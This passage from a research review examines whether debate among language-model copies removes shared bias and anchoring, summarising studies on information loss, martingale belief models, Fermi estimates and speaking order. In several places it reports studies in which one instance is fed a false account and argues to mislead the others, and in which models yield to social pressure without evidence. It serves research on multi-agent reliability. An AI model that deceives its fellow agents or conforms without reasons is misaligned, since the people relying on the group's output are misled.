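### Facts that disappear

Groups can also lose the information that might have corrected them. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 1,044 news issues and 710 personal disputes from Reddit on which human judges had disagreed. GPT-5 broke the background of each case into short facts and marked those that could change a reader's view of it. Human annotators agreed with about 77% of these markings. Each instance then received some of the facts and a starting position of "yes" or "no", and the group discussed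 the case for three rounds.

Before the discussion, the instances' statements together contained practically all the critical facts. The table shows how many were left in the last round when every instance could read all the others:

| Model | Personal disputes | News issues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 76.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78.3% | 71.5% |

Unlike most research on this side of the argument, this study has a control without interaction. GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts on news issues when the instances talked, but 19.2% when they went through three rounds without reading one another's messages. Most of the loss therefore came from the exchange. A fact missing from the last message may still be in an instance's context and available to the model, but a reader of the final messages will not see it, and neither will an instance that joins late.

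The surviving facts were also more general. GPT-5 rated whether they would give a misleading picture of the original case. Between the first and third rounds, the share of misleading pictures rose from 31% to 65% for the personal disputes and from 34% to 58% for news. These ratings come from one model and no human checked them, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

As fewer facts remained in the discussion, the positions converged. The group's majority matched the answer that the same model gave when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on which instances could read each other's messages. Chance would produce a match about half the time, so the model's existing leaning moderately influenced the group, even though the researchers had assigned the starting positions.

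In a separate test, Wan and colleagues took less controversial disputes that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a group discussion of the same cases, the final judgement was wrong 19.2% of the time. Because the test included only cases the single model had got right, discussion could not improve the score. Some of the errors might have appeared even if the model had judged the cases again without discussion.

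Mixing models helped only slightly. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news issues, compared with an average of 56.2% for groups made of only one of these models. Prompting the instances to be stubborn preserved their disagreement but hardly increased the share of facts they kept.

This loss could weaken resistance to anchoring. The car mechanics in Mussweiler and colleagues' experiment resisted a suggested price because they came up with reasons against it. If participants in a discussion drop such reasons but keep repeating a number, the anchor remains in the discussion without the arguments against it.

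Wan and colleagues also showed that one participant can mislead a group. They gave one instance a false account of a news story and had it argue the opposite position, while the others held true but partial evidence. After the discussion, 58.9% of the groups' final outputs contained the false information, and 37.4% of the honest instances included it in their conclusions. GPT-4.1, the model used for all the instances, had identified all of the falsehoods when it could read the full article. An anchored instance is a milder threat because it contributes a skewed number rather than an invented story.

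## The view that copies of one model add little beyond averaging

Discussion may also leave a bias roughly where it was. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Copies of a model share much of their error.
2. Averaging or voting removes only the individual error.
3. Discussion can do better only if, on average, it moves the copies' answers towards the truth.

Most of the disagreement is about how large the shared error is and whether discussion has any tendency to favour the truth.

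### A shared error of 30

Suppose that copies of a model overestimate some quantity by 30 on average, and that their individual answers scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 15. The typical error of one answer, measured as the square root of the average squared error, is

√(30² + 15²) = 33.5

Averaging three independent answers divides the squared scatter by three and leaves the shared error alone:

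√(30² + 15² ÷ 3) = 31.2

Averaging the answers of thirty copies would bring the typical error down to 30.1, and no number of copies would bring it below 30. Without the shared error, averaging three copies would have cut the typical error from 15 to 8.7.

Now suppose the copies talk, and each moves its answer part of the way towards the others'. Answers of 43, 45 and 47 might become 44, 45 and 46. The average is still 45, but the individual answers are now closer to it, so the typical error of a single copy falls from 33.5 towards 31.2. An experimenter who scored only individual copies would credit the discussion with an improvement that averaging alone provides.

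If every copy has read the same planted number, the average of their answers has the same expected anchoring index as a single answer.

### Why expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues proved a theorem about discussion for questions with a fixed list of answers. They model each copy's beliefs as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer. The copy's belief in an answer is that colour's share of the balls. The copy draws a ball at random, states the matching answer and puts the ball back. It then reads the answers from all the copies, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each.

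For example, let three copies each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, a belief of 60% in the right answer. After one round, there are four possible outcomes:

| Copies that stated the right answer | Probability | New belief in the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

Weighted by their probabilities, the new beliefs average exactly 60%. The same holds for any starting belief p. If the urn contains A balls and the copy reads n answers, the expected new belief is

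(A × p + n × p) ÷ (A + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity like this a martingale, because its expected next value always equals its current value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example.

Single debates can still go well or badly. In the example, belief in the right answer rises 65% of the time and falls 35% of the time, but the falls are larger. Discussion can also make a majority vote slightly less accurate, because the copies have all read the same answers and are more likely to be wrong together. A majority vote of the three copies is right 64.8% of the time before discussion and 64.2% after one round.

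The proof requires each instance's belief to equal the average belief of the instances it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, and so does an instance that only rereads its own answers. Copies arranged in a chain or a ring may not, because they read different answers and their beliefs can diverge. Groups of different models may not meet it either, although their pooled belief may still be a martingale.

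A more important assumption is that every stated answer adds one ball, whatever reasoning comes with it, so a copy in this model can't notice a mistake. The theorem therefore shows what happens if copies only count answers. Experiments are needed to find out whether real models do more than that.

Choi and colleagues also proved that if each copy is even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any other answer, a vote among enough copies is almost certain to be right. By the same reasoning, if anchoring on a planted number makes a wrong answer the most likely one, adding votes makes the group more likely to choose it.

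### Debate compared with voting

Choi and colleagues compared debate among five copies with a vote over five undiscussed answers. These are the average accuracies on seven benchmarks when every copy could read all the others:

| Model | Single answer | Debate, two rounds | Debate, five rounds | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.0% | 73.8% | 70.5% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.3% | 67.6% | 72.4% |

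Voting beat debate on average with both models, but Qwen's overall result is misleading because debate's whole deficit came from arithmetic and school maths. On the other five benchmarks, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and voting averaged 69.1%. The hopeful view would predict the opposite pattern, since sums are the easiest answers to check.

Something about the discussion, perhaps the longer prompts, seems to have made Qwen worse at arithmetic. A single answer was right 81% of the time, but after the first exchange the copies averaged only 54%. Accuracy then stayed close to 49% for the next four rounds. The martingale fits those later rounds fairly well, but not the initial drop.

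Which method scores higher can depend on how software extracts the final answer from a response. With Du and colleagues' extraction method, debate between copies of Qwen scored 75.3% on school maths, compared with 67.0% for voting. When Choi and colleagues told the copies to put their answers in a standard format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%. Some of debate's early success may therefore have come from answers that were easier for software to read.

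With three copies of GPT-4, debate and voting scored within 1.6 percentage points of each other on each of four benchmarks. GPT-4 is now an old model, and it was already close to perfect on the arithmetic problems.

Choi and colleagues also tried a version, unusable in practice, in which a copy kept its answer once it was right. On formal logic, this raised Qwen's accuracy after five rounds from 50.0% to 68.3%, which suggests that copies often reach a right answer and then abandon it. But this method also keeps lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a copy that guessed at random until it was right would score 97% after five guesses.

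### How similar answers reinforce each other

Estornell and Liu reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Multi-LLM Debate*, using a different theoretical model. In their theory, a copy infers which underlying idea best explains the question and all the responses it has read, then answers according to that idea. The copy multiplies its support for each idea by how well that idea explains each response.

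Suppose a copy starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the right idea, then reads three responses from other copies, each twice as likely if the mistaken idea is true. If it treats the responses as independent evidence, it shifts the odds towards the mistaken idea by a factor of 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, which makes them 2 to 1 in favour of the mistaken idea. But the copies' responses are not independent, so it has in effect counted one mistake three times.

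Estornell and Liu derived three results:

- As the number of copies grows, the chance that another round changes their favoured idea falls to zero.
- As the number of similar responses grows, they drown out the other responses and even the question.
- The more members share a misconception, the lower the group's expected accuracy at the end.

The first two describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, and they don't show how strong the effect is in a group of three. Still, the theory covers a danger that Choi and colleagues' model leaves out by treating copies as identical. If only some members start with a misconception, their agreement can mislead the others.

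In experiments with GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, Estornell and Liu showed each model 11 responses and varied how many gave a particular answer. The models were more likely to repeat that answer when more of the responses gave it. On three of four benchmarks, debate also helped less when the opening answers were more alike. The exception was arithmetic, where their measure of similarity did not work well.

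The accuracy gains varied greatly between tasks. Six copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for ten rounds improved from 53% to 88% on arithmetic, but only from 73% to 74% on exam questions and from 61% to 63% on questions about common misconceptions. The starting figures are for single answers, so part of each gain may come from pooling the copies' answers rather than from debate.

### Shared error in rough estimates

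The best measurement of shared error in numerical guesses comes from Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They had fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, answer 529 Fermi problems hundreds of times each. These problems ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. The researchers measured error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high had an error of 1.

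For the median model, 91% of the variation in error across questions came from mistakes common to all its answers to a question, compared with 80% in the invented example (30² ÷ (30² + 15²)). Averaging thirty answers reduced the median model's error by 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, averaging would have reduced it by 74–79%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič then let groups of five copies read each other's answers and revise their own twice. The spread within the groups fell by 93%. For 12 of the 15 models, three or more of the five copies gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. The shared part of the error fell by only 0.9%.

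The average error was 2.28 orders of magnitude for one copy, 2.25 for the average of five copies and 2.23 after debate. An error of 2.23 means being wrong by a factor of about 170, even though the team capped the largest errors. In the last round, the groups were nearly unanimous despite being this far off.

A second set of runs included a control in which copies were asked again without reading each other's answers. Revising alone reduced the error by 0.029, and revising after reading the other copies reduced it by 0.021, a difference that could be due to chance. The spread of answers nearly doubled when copies revised alone and fell by more than three quarters when they read each other. Discussion therefore produced the agreement, but the small gain in accuracy seems to have come from the extra attempts.

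None of the prompts contained a planted number, but all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if their estimates were pulled towards about a million. This tendency accounted for about 17% of the variation in shared error.

When Fortuna and Bertalanič averaged answers from five similarly accurate models, without any discussion between the models, the error was 6.6% lower than for groups of copies of one model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried reliably beat a group of copies of the most accurate model.

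The results may not apply to the strongest current models. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned extended reasoning off and limited responses to 1,024 tokens. One of their prompts also asked for the number before the reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have improved the first estimate. Runs that used only a revised prompt gave almost the same share of common error. Because of a software bug, some copies also saw the wrong number from another copy, but excluding the affected groups did not change the result for same-model debate.

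Averaging can help more on other tasks. On 15 questions about counting objects in containers, it reduced the error of one model, gpt-oss-20b, by 22%. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (Brenne and Meske, 2026) averaged estimates from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on eight tasks and reduced error by up to 37 percentage points. It measured percentage error, which counts an answer ten times too high as 900% wrong and one ten times too low as 90% wrong. Much of the gain could therefore come from removing the influence of a few huge overestimates.

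Averaging becomes more useful if individual error is larger than Fortuna and Bertalanič found, but discussion does not necessarily add anything beyond averaging. For example, in the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, copies showed no detectable gain from discussing jars of disks.

### Logic puzzles and wrong majorities

Debate has a much better chance of helping with logic puzzles, because every proposed solution can be tested against the clues. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, used puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. A group of instances had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each instance first solved the whole puzzle alone. The group then discussed one character at a time, and instances could revise their answer for that character after each discussion.

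Wu and colleagues varied the strength of the models, the mix of the group and the procedure separately:

- **Strength** mattered most. Three copies of GPT-5-nano beat three copies of the weaker GPT-4.1-mini at every level of difficulty.
- **Mixing** strong models gave a modest further gain over strong copies.
- **Procedure** made little difference. Groups did not reliably improve when instances could see each other's confidence, choose the order of discussion or go through the puzzle twice.

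Performance improved greatly after debate. On puzzles with four characters, groups found the complete solution 17% of the time before debate and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. Individual instances improved too, from 35% to 77% on the smaller puzzles and from 23% to 45% on the larger ones.

These gains are much bigger than the martingale would allow, but discussion may not explain all of them. Wu and colleagues report no re-asking control, and working through a puzzle one character at a time may be a better method than solving it all at once. When a group could not agree on a role, a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke the tie, which could also have raised the group scores.

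When instances started out agreeing with a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to the right role in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 30.0%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite switched in only 3.6%. Instances that started in a right majority stayed right more than 97% of the time. Models that only counted answers would treat right and wrong majorities alike, so the stronger models were probably checking the logic. However, they might have found the same mistakes alone, and they were usually debating different models rather than copies of themselves.

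### When a correct argument counts for more

The main reply to the martingale result is that real instances read each other's reasons as well as their answers. Suppose that each right answer in the urn example comes with a slightly better argument and so adds 1.5 balls instead of one. The expected belief in the right answer then rises from 60% to 63.5% in one round. If the wrong answers have the more persuasive arguments, it falls to 56.4%.

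Two papers prove more general versions of this. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that expected belief rises if instances give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows that each instance's private criticism of what it has read also raises expected belief, provided that training has made this criticism favour the truth. Both proofs depend on conditions that a given model may not meet.

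*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a competing theory that also implies debate can beat voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this theory is compatible with the martingale result because the two rest on different assumptions. Hu and colleagues assume that at least one opening response fits the truth better than any alternative, and that the other debaters can draw on it. Choi and colleagues assume that no response has such an advantage.

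*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this view. It separates two steps that debate needs, an instance proposing the right answer and the group then recognising it. Debate does better than a vote when it recovers a right answer that was outvoted or finds one that no instance had proposed, and worse when it replaces a correct vote with a wrong answer.

For example, suppose that several copies answer 100 questions and their vote is right on 70. On another 12, at least one copy proposes the right answer but is outvoted, and on the other 18 no copy proposes it. If debate corrects 4 of the 12 and 1 of the 18 but changes 3 of the 70 from right to wrong, it gains two questions overall. When all the copies make the same mistake, there is no outvoted right answer for debate to recover.

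To test whether models recognise correct reasoning, Zhao and colleagues took debates in which both right and wrong answers had appeared. They removed the answers from the accompanying reasoning and matched right and wrong reasoning for length. On both science and general exam questions, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B favoured the right answer more after reading the right reasoning than after reading the wrong reasoning. The smallest of the four average differences was about a sevenfold increase in the odds of the right answer. Copying can't easily explain this, because the text no longer stated an answer.

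In the same paper, ordinary debate also beat a vote over twenty answers, by 74.8% to 71.6% for Qwen and by 60.1% to 58.2% for OLMo. Most of Qwen's lead came from one set of 60 moral questions, where its accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without that set, the lead shrinks to 0.8 points. An older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, showed little gain over voting, as the martingale would predict. More capable models may therefore be better at recognising a good argument, which would make the older null results less relevant.

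### Whether a planted number can be refuted

A reader can check sums and logic puzzles step by step. Factual questions are less predictable, because a model may recognise a name it failed to recall but may also accept a plausible invented one.

Rough estimates usually contain little that can be checked. In one of Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, models listed the factors of an estimate and software multiplied them. The average error rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, so the problem was mainly that the models had chosen the wrong factors or given them the wrong values, not that they multiplied badly. If one copy badly misjudges how many households own a piano, another copy with the same training is likely to misjudge it too.

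An irrelevant anchor is harder still to refute. If an instance is told that a slot machine stopped on 114 and then estimates a pelican's weight, its message is more likely to mention the bird's large body and heavy bill, which are real reasons to guess high, than the slot machine. Another instance could point out that the slot machine is irrelevant, but that would not show how far the number had shifted the estimate.

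A critic has more to examine when an anchor looks informative. If the prompt attributes the number to an expert, the critic can challenge the basis for the claim or compare the claim with something more reliable, though it may also reject a good hint by mistake.

Even a group that is good at recognising better answers needs a member to propose one, and when every copy has read the anchor, none of them may do so. A copy that has not read it can propose an estimate without the anchor's skew, although it may have no better argument for its estimate than the others have for theirs.

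## Whether everyone saw the planted number or only one participant

If every instance in a group has read the planted number, none of them can offer an estimate free of its influence. If only one has read it, the others may outvote that instance, persuade it to change its estimate, or shift their own estimates towards it. Debate could therefore reduce anchoring in some groups and spread it in others.

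No experiment seems to have shown a planted number to some or all of the language models in a group and measured their anchoring before and after a discussion, as in the factorial design described earlier, for facts, probabilities or value judgements. The nearest evidence comes from arithmetic models of discussion and from experiments that gave some members of a group a false passage, a wrong belief or a biased hint.

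### What averaging alone would do

The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed one of the simplest models of discussion. In each round, every participant replaces its answer with a weighted average of all the answers, including its own. Suppose three instances estimate a quantity whose true value is 100. One has read a high number and answers 160, while the other two answer 100. With equal weights, each instance's next answer is

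(100 + 100 + 160) ÷ 3 = 120

The anchored instance's error shrinks from 60 to 20, but the two instances that were right are now wrong by 20 each. The group's average is still 120 after the discussion. A researcher would report an improvement after squaring the errors, because squaring gives more weight to one large error than to three small ones, but would report a fall from two to none after counting correct answers.

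Participants may not give up their first answers so completely. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each of them holds on to part of its first answer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, write the rule in a form equivalent to

new answer = (1 − λ) × own first answer + λ × weighted average of current answers

If λ is 0.5, the two unaffected instances move to 110 and the anchored one moves to 140. The average is still 120, so further rounds change nothing. When the researchers prompted model agents to hold on to their initial beliefs, the median λ was about 0.25. In this example, that would give 105, 105 and 150.

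Without such a prompt, models may agree too readily. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), each agent started from the answer one person had given before a group discussion. The model groups reached full consensus far more often than the human groups had.

The median behaves differently from the average, and its behaviour depends on how many instances saw the number:

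| Instances that saw the number | First answers | Median without discussion | Median after DeGroot averaging | Median after Friedkin–Johnsen, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100, 100, 160 | 100 | 120 | 110 |
| Two | 100, 160, 160 | 160 | 140 | 150 |
| Three | 160, 160, 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |

When one instance is anchored, the median of the first answers is exactly right and discussion makes it worse, but when two are anchored, discussion improves it. The same mechanical averaging would look like bias spreading in the first group and bias being corrected in the second, even though no instance considered any arguments.

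If everyone gives the anchored instance half the weight and splits the rest equally between the other two, the group moves to 130 instead of 120. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that language models are likely to concentrate weight in this way, because a model with limited attention uses only some of the messages it receives. In their theory, if agents focus narrowly enough on the most prominent sources, the group's estimate is no more reliable than an average of eight independent estimates, however many agents take part. An anchored instance in a prominent position could then pull a large group almost as far as a small one.

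In both models, every answer stays within the range of the first answers, so a group in which everyone has seen the number can escape its influence only if some instance proposes a new estimate.

### False passages instead of numbers

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the missing one. Three copies of a model debated for up to five turns after none, one, two or all of them received a false passage. No copy was told to deceive the others. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and gpt-oss-120b. The questions covered facts that take several steps to work out, common-sense puzzles with two possible answers, and everyday moral judgements with an accepted answer, but did not include probability forecasts.

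For each debate, the researchers also took a majority vote over three independent answers, with the false passage in the same number of prompts. Comparing the two results shows whether a group resists the passage because its members debate or only because most of them never read it.

When only one of the three copies had read the passage, debate was never reliably better than the independent vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate itself ended in a vote. When two or three copies had read the passage, debate beat the independent vote by up to 24 points for GLM and gpt-oss. For Llama, debate helped only on the moral questions and, when all three copies had read the passage, on the factual ones. On the common-sense puzzles, Llama's debates did worse than the independent vote.

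The results for one and two exposed copies look much like the table of medians. The gains with three exposed copies do not, because averaging can't correct a mistake that every copy starts with. Those copies must have drawn on something besides the passage, presumably the model's existing knowledge. But the debating copies had several turns and the independent ones had only one, so some of the gain might have come from reconsidering alone. Debates in which every copy had read the passage also still scored 16 to 45 points below a single copy that had not read it.

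In debates with one exposed copy, an unexposed copy that disagreed with it was no more likely to adopt its answer than to adopt the answer of another unexposed copy it disagreed with. The exposed copy had more influence overall only because it disagreed with the others more often. Unexposed copies rarely persuaded exposed ones either. In groups of five working on the common-sense puzzles, only 10% to 36% of the exposed copies that started out wrong had the right answer by their last turn. When the unexposed majority prevailed, it was usually by outvoting the exposed copies.

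These results probably transfer better to anchors that look informative than to random ones, such as a slot-machine result, because a false passage gives the reader a claim to believe and repeat. In tests on single copies of a model, passages irrelevant to the question changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. The debates also used only passages that two other models had confirmed as misleading, and these did much more damage than the average passage.

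### What an unaffected member contributes

On the common-sense puzzles, Becker and colleagues also gave some copies a true passage. Showing a true passage to one copy gave the group 48% to 81% of the benefit of showing it to all three, while showing a false passage to one copy caused only 25% to 28% of the corresponding harm. This is encouraging for debate, but an instance that just hasn't seen a planted number has no true passage to cite.

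In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case by giving some model judges a true general belief about a topic and others a false one. Panels of three to seven judges then read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments, and in some versions they deliberated afterward. When the judges were copies of one model, minorities that started out right switched answers more often than minorities that started out wrong, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels of different models, minorities that started out wrong switched more often.

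The panels of copies resemble a group in which two instances have seen a planted number and the third has not. The third is right but outnumbered, so the other two may still prevail. However, the judges chose between two statements, so they could not settle on something in between, as instances with different numbers can.

A second unaffected instance might serve as an ally to the first, since among people a single dissenter can make it much easier for someone else to resist a majority. The evidence from models is mixed. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), one earlier study found that even a small share of correct answers among the others reduced conformity on visual tasks, while another found that a single correct ally increased conformity on multiple-choice questions in most models. A third found that a dissenter can reduce conformity even by giving a different wrong answer. So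 if several instances say 160, one that says 90 might help another stay at 100.

### Another participant's answer is itself an anchor

During a debate, an instance that has not read the planted number is still exposed to its influence, because it reads the anchored instance's answer of 160 before giving its own. This is very close to the standard anchoring procedure.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier score affects model judges. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with at least 4 needed for acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from the range below 4, so it carried no information about the text.

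| Model | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell reliably in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, though the fall in Llama-3.3-70B was tiny. The effect was much weaker for code reviews than for summaries, creative writing or factual answers. In a separate test on human-labelled company data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and turned 10% of correct judgements into the wrong label. On the scoring task where the researchers tried remedies, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score reduced the overall effect.

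It is less clear that the number itself caused the change in scores. The prompt with the previous score differed from the plain one in several ways, and every previous score was a failing one. In closer tests on GPT-4.1, adding the information about a previous score changed the judges' scores markedly, but raising or lowering that previous score made little further difference. An anchoring index comparing high and low previous scores would therefore have been small. The judges may simply have treated the score as a sign that an earlier judge had rejected the text. This was a reasonable inference from a misleading hint, because nothing in the prompt identified the score as random.

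Other participants can move an estimate without giving a number. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) had models act as senior associates on an audit team. In one case, a company had set aside $850,000 for unpaid customer debts, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million. The model gave its own estimate, and then somebody told it the estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence.

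Across twelve settings, the models generally revised their estimates after a challenge from the partner in charge, a colleague of equal rank or a reviewer from another firm, but in most settings they did not yield to the client's finance chief. Promising the models a career benefit made them yield less, and they identified the promise as a threat to their independence. Some models moved in whichever direction the challenger wanted, while others moved only towards the more cautious figure.

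The cases have no correct answer, so Wang could measure how far answers moved but not whether they became more accurate. The results are still strong evidence of conformity, because the challenges gave no reasons for changing an answer. They also show that the speaker's role matters, which is one argument for hiding who said what. In a debate, two anchored instances could move a third just by telling it that its estimate is too low.

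An error does more damage when several participants read the same version of it. Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, where 600 people worked in groups of four to estimate a room's temperature on an unfamiliar scale. After the first of 25 rounds, they could see one another's previous estimates. In some groups, each reader saw a separately distorted copy of those estimates, while in others the shared record was distorted before anyone read it, so several people could see the same wrong number.

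The researchers calculated that errors in the shared record have three times as much variance at the level of a four-person group as errors of the same size that differ between readers, because shared errors don't cancel out. On average over the experiment, 7.5% of participants in groups with shared errors were close to their peers but far from the truth, compared with 2.9% when each reader saw a different distortion.

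The same experiment shows that a bias everyone starts with can survive discussion. People's first estimates were 14 to 18 units too low on average, probably because many of the true temperatures seemed implausibly hot for a room. A thermometer display showed them the correct temperature in every round, though they had heard that it might be unreliable. In groups whose members saw one another's estimates without distortion, the average was still about 12 units too low in the last rounds. A group's shared initial bias also predicted its members' later errors better than their individual biases did.

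GPT agents given the same task became less confident when the messages were distorted, but they did not share people's tendency to start too low or their vulnerability to errors in the shared record. The human result therefore shows how shared errors can cause problems, but it does not prove that debating models would behave the same way.

### Who speaks first

When participants speak in turn, the order determines who reads an anchored answer before forming a view. Suppose the three instances with estimates of 160, 100 and 100 announce them one at a time, and each listener moves halfway towards every number it hears.

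If the anchored instance speaks first, the other two move to 130 before either has spoken. They each announce 130, so nobody hears their original estimate of 100, and the round ends with estimates of 137.5, 130 and 130. If the anchored instance speaks last, it hears 100 twice and comes down to 115 before speaking, and the round ends at 107.5, 107.5 and 115. After many rounds under the same rule, the group agrees on about 134 in the first case and about 109 in the second.

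Xu and colleagues measured the effect of speaking order in real models, using ten pairs of models and four multiple-choice benchmarks. Each group had two copies of a weaker model and one instance of a stronger model, which spoke either first or last in all four rounds. When the two sides had disagreed when asked separately and the group settled on one of their answers, it chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Accuracy over all questions fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

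As a remedy, they prompted the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. This raised its influence by 9.6 percentage points, a little under half of what it had lost, and accuracy by 1.6 points. Prompting it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. The remedy only works when applied to the right participant, since accuracy fell by 2.4 points when the researchers made the two weaker copies less agreeable instead. With a planted number, the participants may not know which of them has been affected, and making them all less agreeable would protect the anchored estimate along with the sound ones.

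Giving the stronger model more influence did not always help, either. Making it stubborn and the weaker copies agreeable gave it more influence than only making it stubborn, but the group was slightly less accurate, so the weaker copies evidently contributed something useful.

Two other studies also suggest that the start of a discussion affects its outcome. *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026) found that arguing first gave a model a persuasive advantage, regardless of which model it was or which side it took. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026), where agents held different pieces of evidence and one agent might be deceptive, discussion amplified the initial direction of the pooled evidence.

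Becker and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. Copies that disagreed with the misinformed member adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. The two findings may be compatible, because copies that still disagreed after the misinformed member spoke first had probably already read its answer and resisted it once, whereas those that disagreed when it spoke last had not yet had a chance to be persuaded. In debates that ended by consensus, the last speaker's answer also became the group's answer.

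*Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation* (Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, 2024) used a simulation to show that speaking order can affect a group's decision even when its members don't reason badly. The simulated groups had 3 to 99 members, and each member started with a random ranking of three options. Members announced their rankings in a fixed order. After each announcement, the others adjusted their own rankings towards the speaker's, making the smallest change that reflected how much weight they gave the speaker. At the end, majority votes between pairs of options produced a group ranking.

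In groups of three, the first speaker's original ranking was closest to the group's, or tied for closest, 54% of the time, compared with 25% for members who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight. In large groups, the figures were about 36% and 8%. In groups of three, carrying the most weight mattered more than speaking first, but its advantage disappeared as groups grew. In groups of 23 or more, a member with both advantages always came closest.

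The philosophers conclude that anchoring can be a structural bias of deliberation, meaning that the procedure produces it even if no participant makes an error. They report that Hartmann and Rafiee Rad found the same effect for probability judgements in 2020. As in the example of 160, 100 and 100, the effect arises because later speakers announce opinions that the first speaker has already changed.

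"Rational" here means only that the participants change their minds no more than necessary. By assumption, they move towards whatever they hear. A better reasoner would notice that the later speakers had already heard the first one, and would not count their agreement as independent support. A language model instance that can read the whole exchange in order could in principle make this correction, but Xu and colleagues' result suggests that models don't fully make it. Du and colleagues' procedure avoids the problem in the first round because the instances give their opening answers independently.

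### Biased hints to a doctor

In medicine, researchers have planted a bias in only one member of a group. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, simulated consultations with instances of GPT-4.1. One played the doctor, who talked to a patient, could order tests and could then consult a specialist for up to five turns. Another wrote hints for the doctor, and the researchers inserted each hint at the point where the doctor's working diagnosis had changed most sharply in an earlier run without hints.

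For each of nine cognitive biases, the hint steered the doctor towards a wrong area of medicine with reasoning that reflected the bias. On 50 cases, the doctor's final diagnosis was right 50% of the time both without a hint and with the anchoring hint. Across the nine biases, accuracy ranged from 44% for overconfidence to 52% for judging by resemblance to a typical case. That is a difference of only four diagnoses, which may be due to chance.

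This does not show that discussion corrected the anchoring. The study did not include a doctor who received the same hint but could not consult the specialist, so the hint may never have had an effect. The hint also only suggested where to look and did not contain a number.

A smaller part of the study suggests that a group can fail to correct an error caused by a wrong hint. It used 25 cases that had a suitable moment for a hint both before and during the specialist consultation. Without hints, the doctor was right in 60% of these cases. A plain wrong hint during the conversation with the patient reduced this to 32%, even though the doctor could still ask a specialist afterwards. The same kind of hint during the specialist consultation reduced it to 40%. The first drop was seven cases, so its exact size is uncertain, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that one unaffected colleague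 is enough to correct the error.

### Hidden anchors

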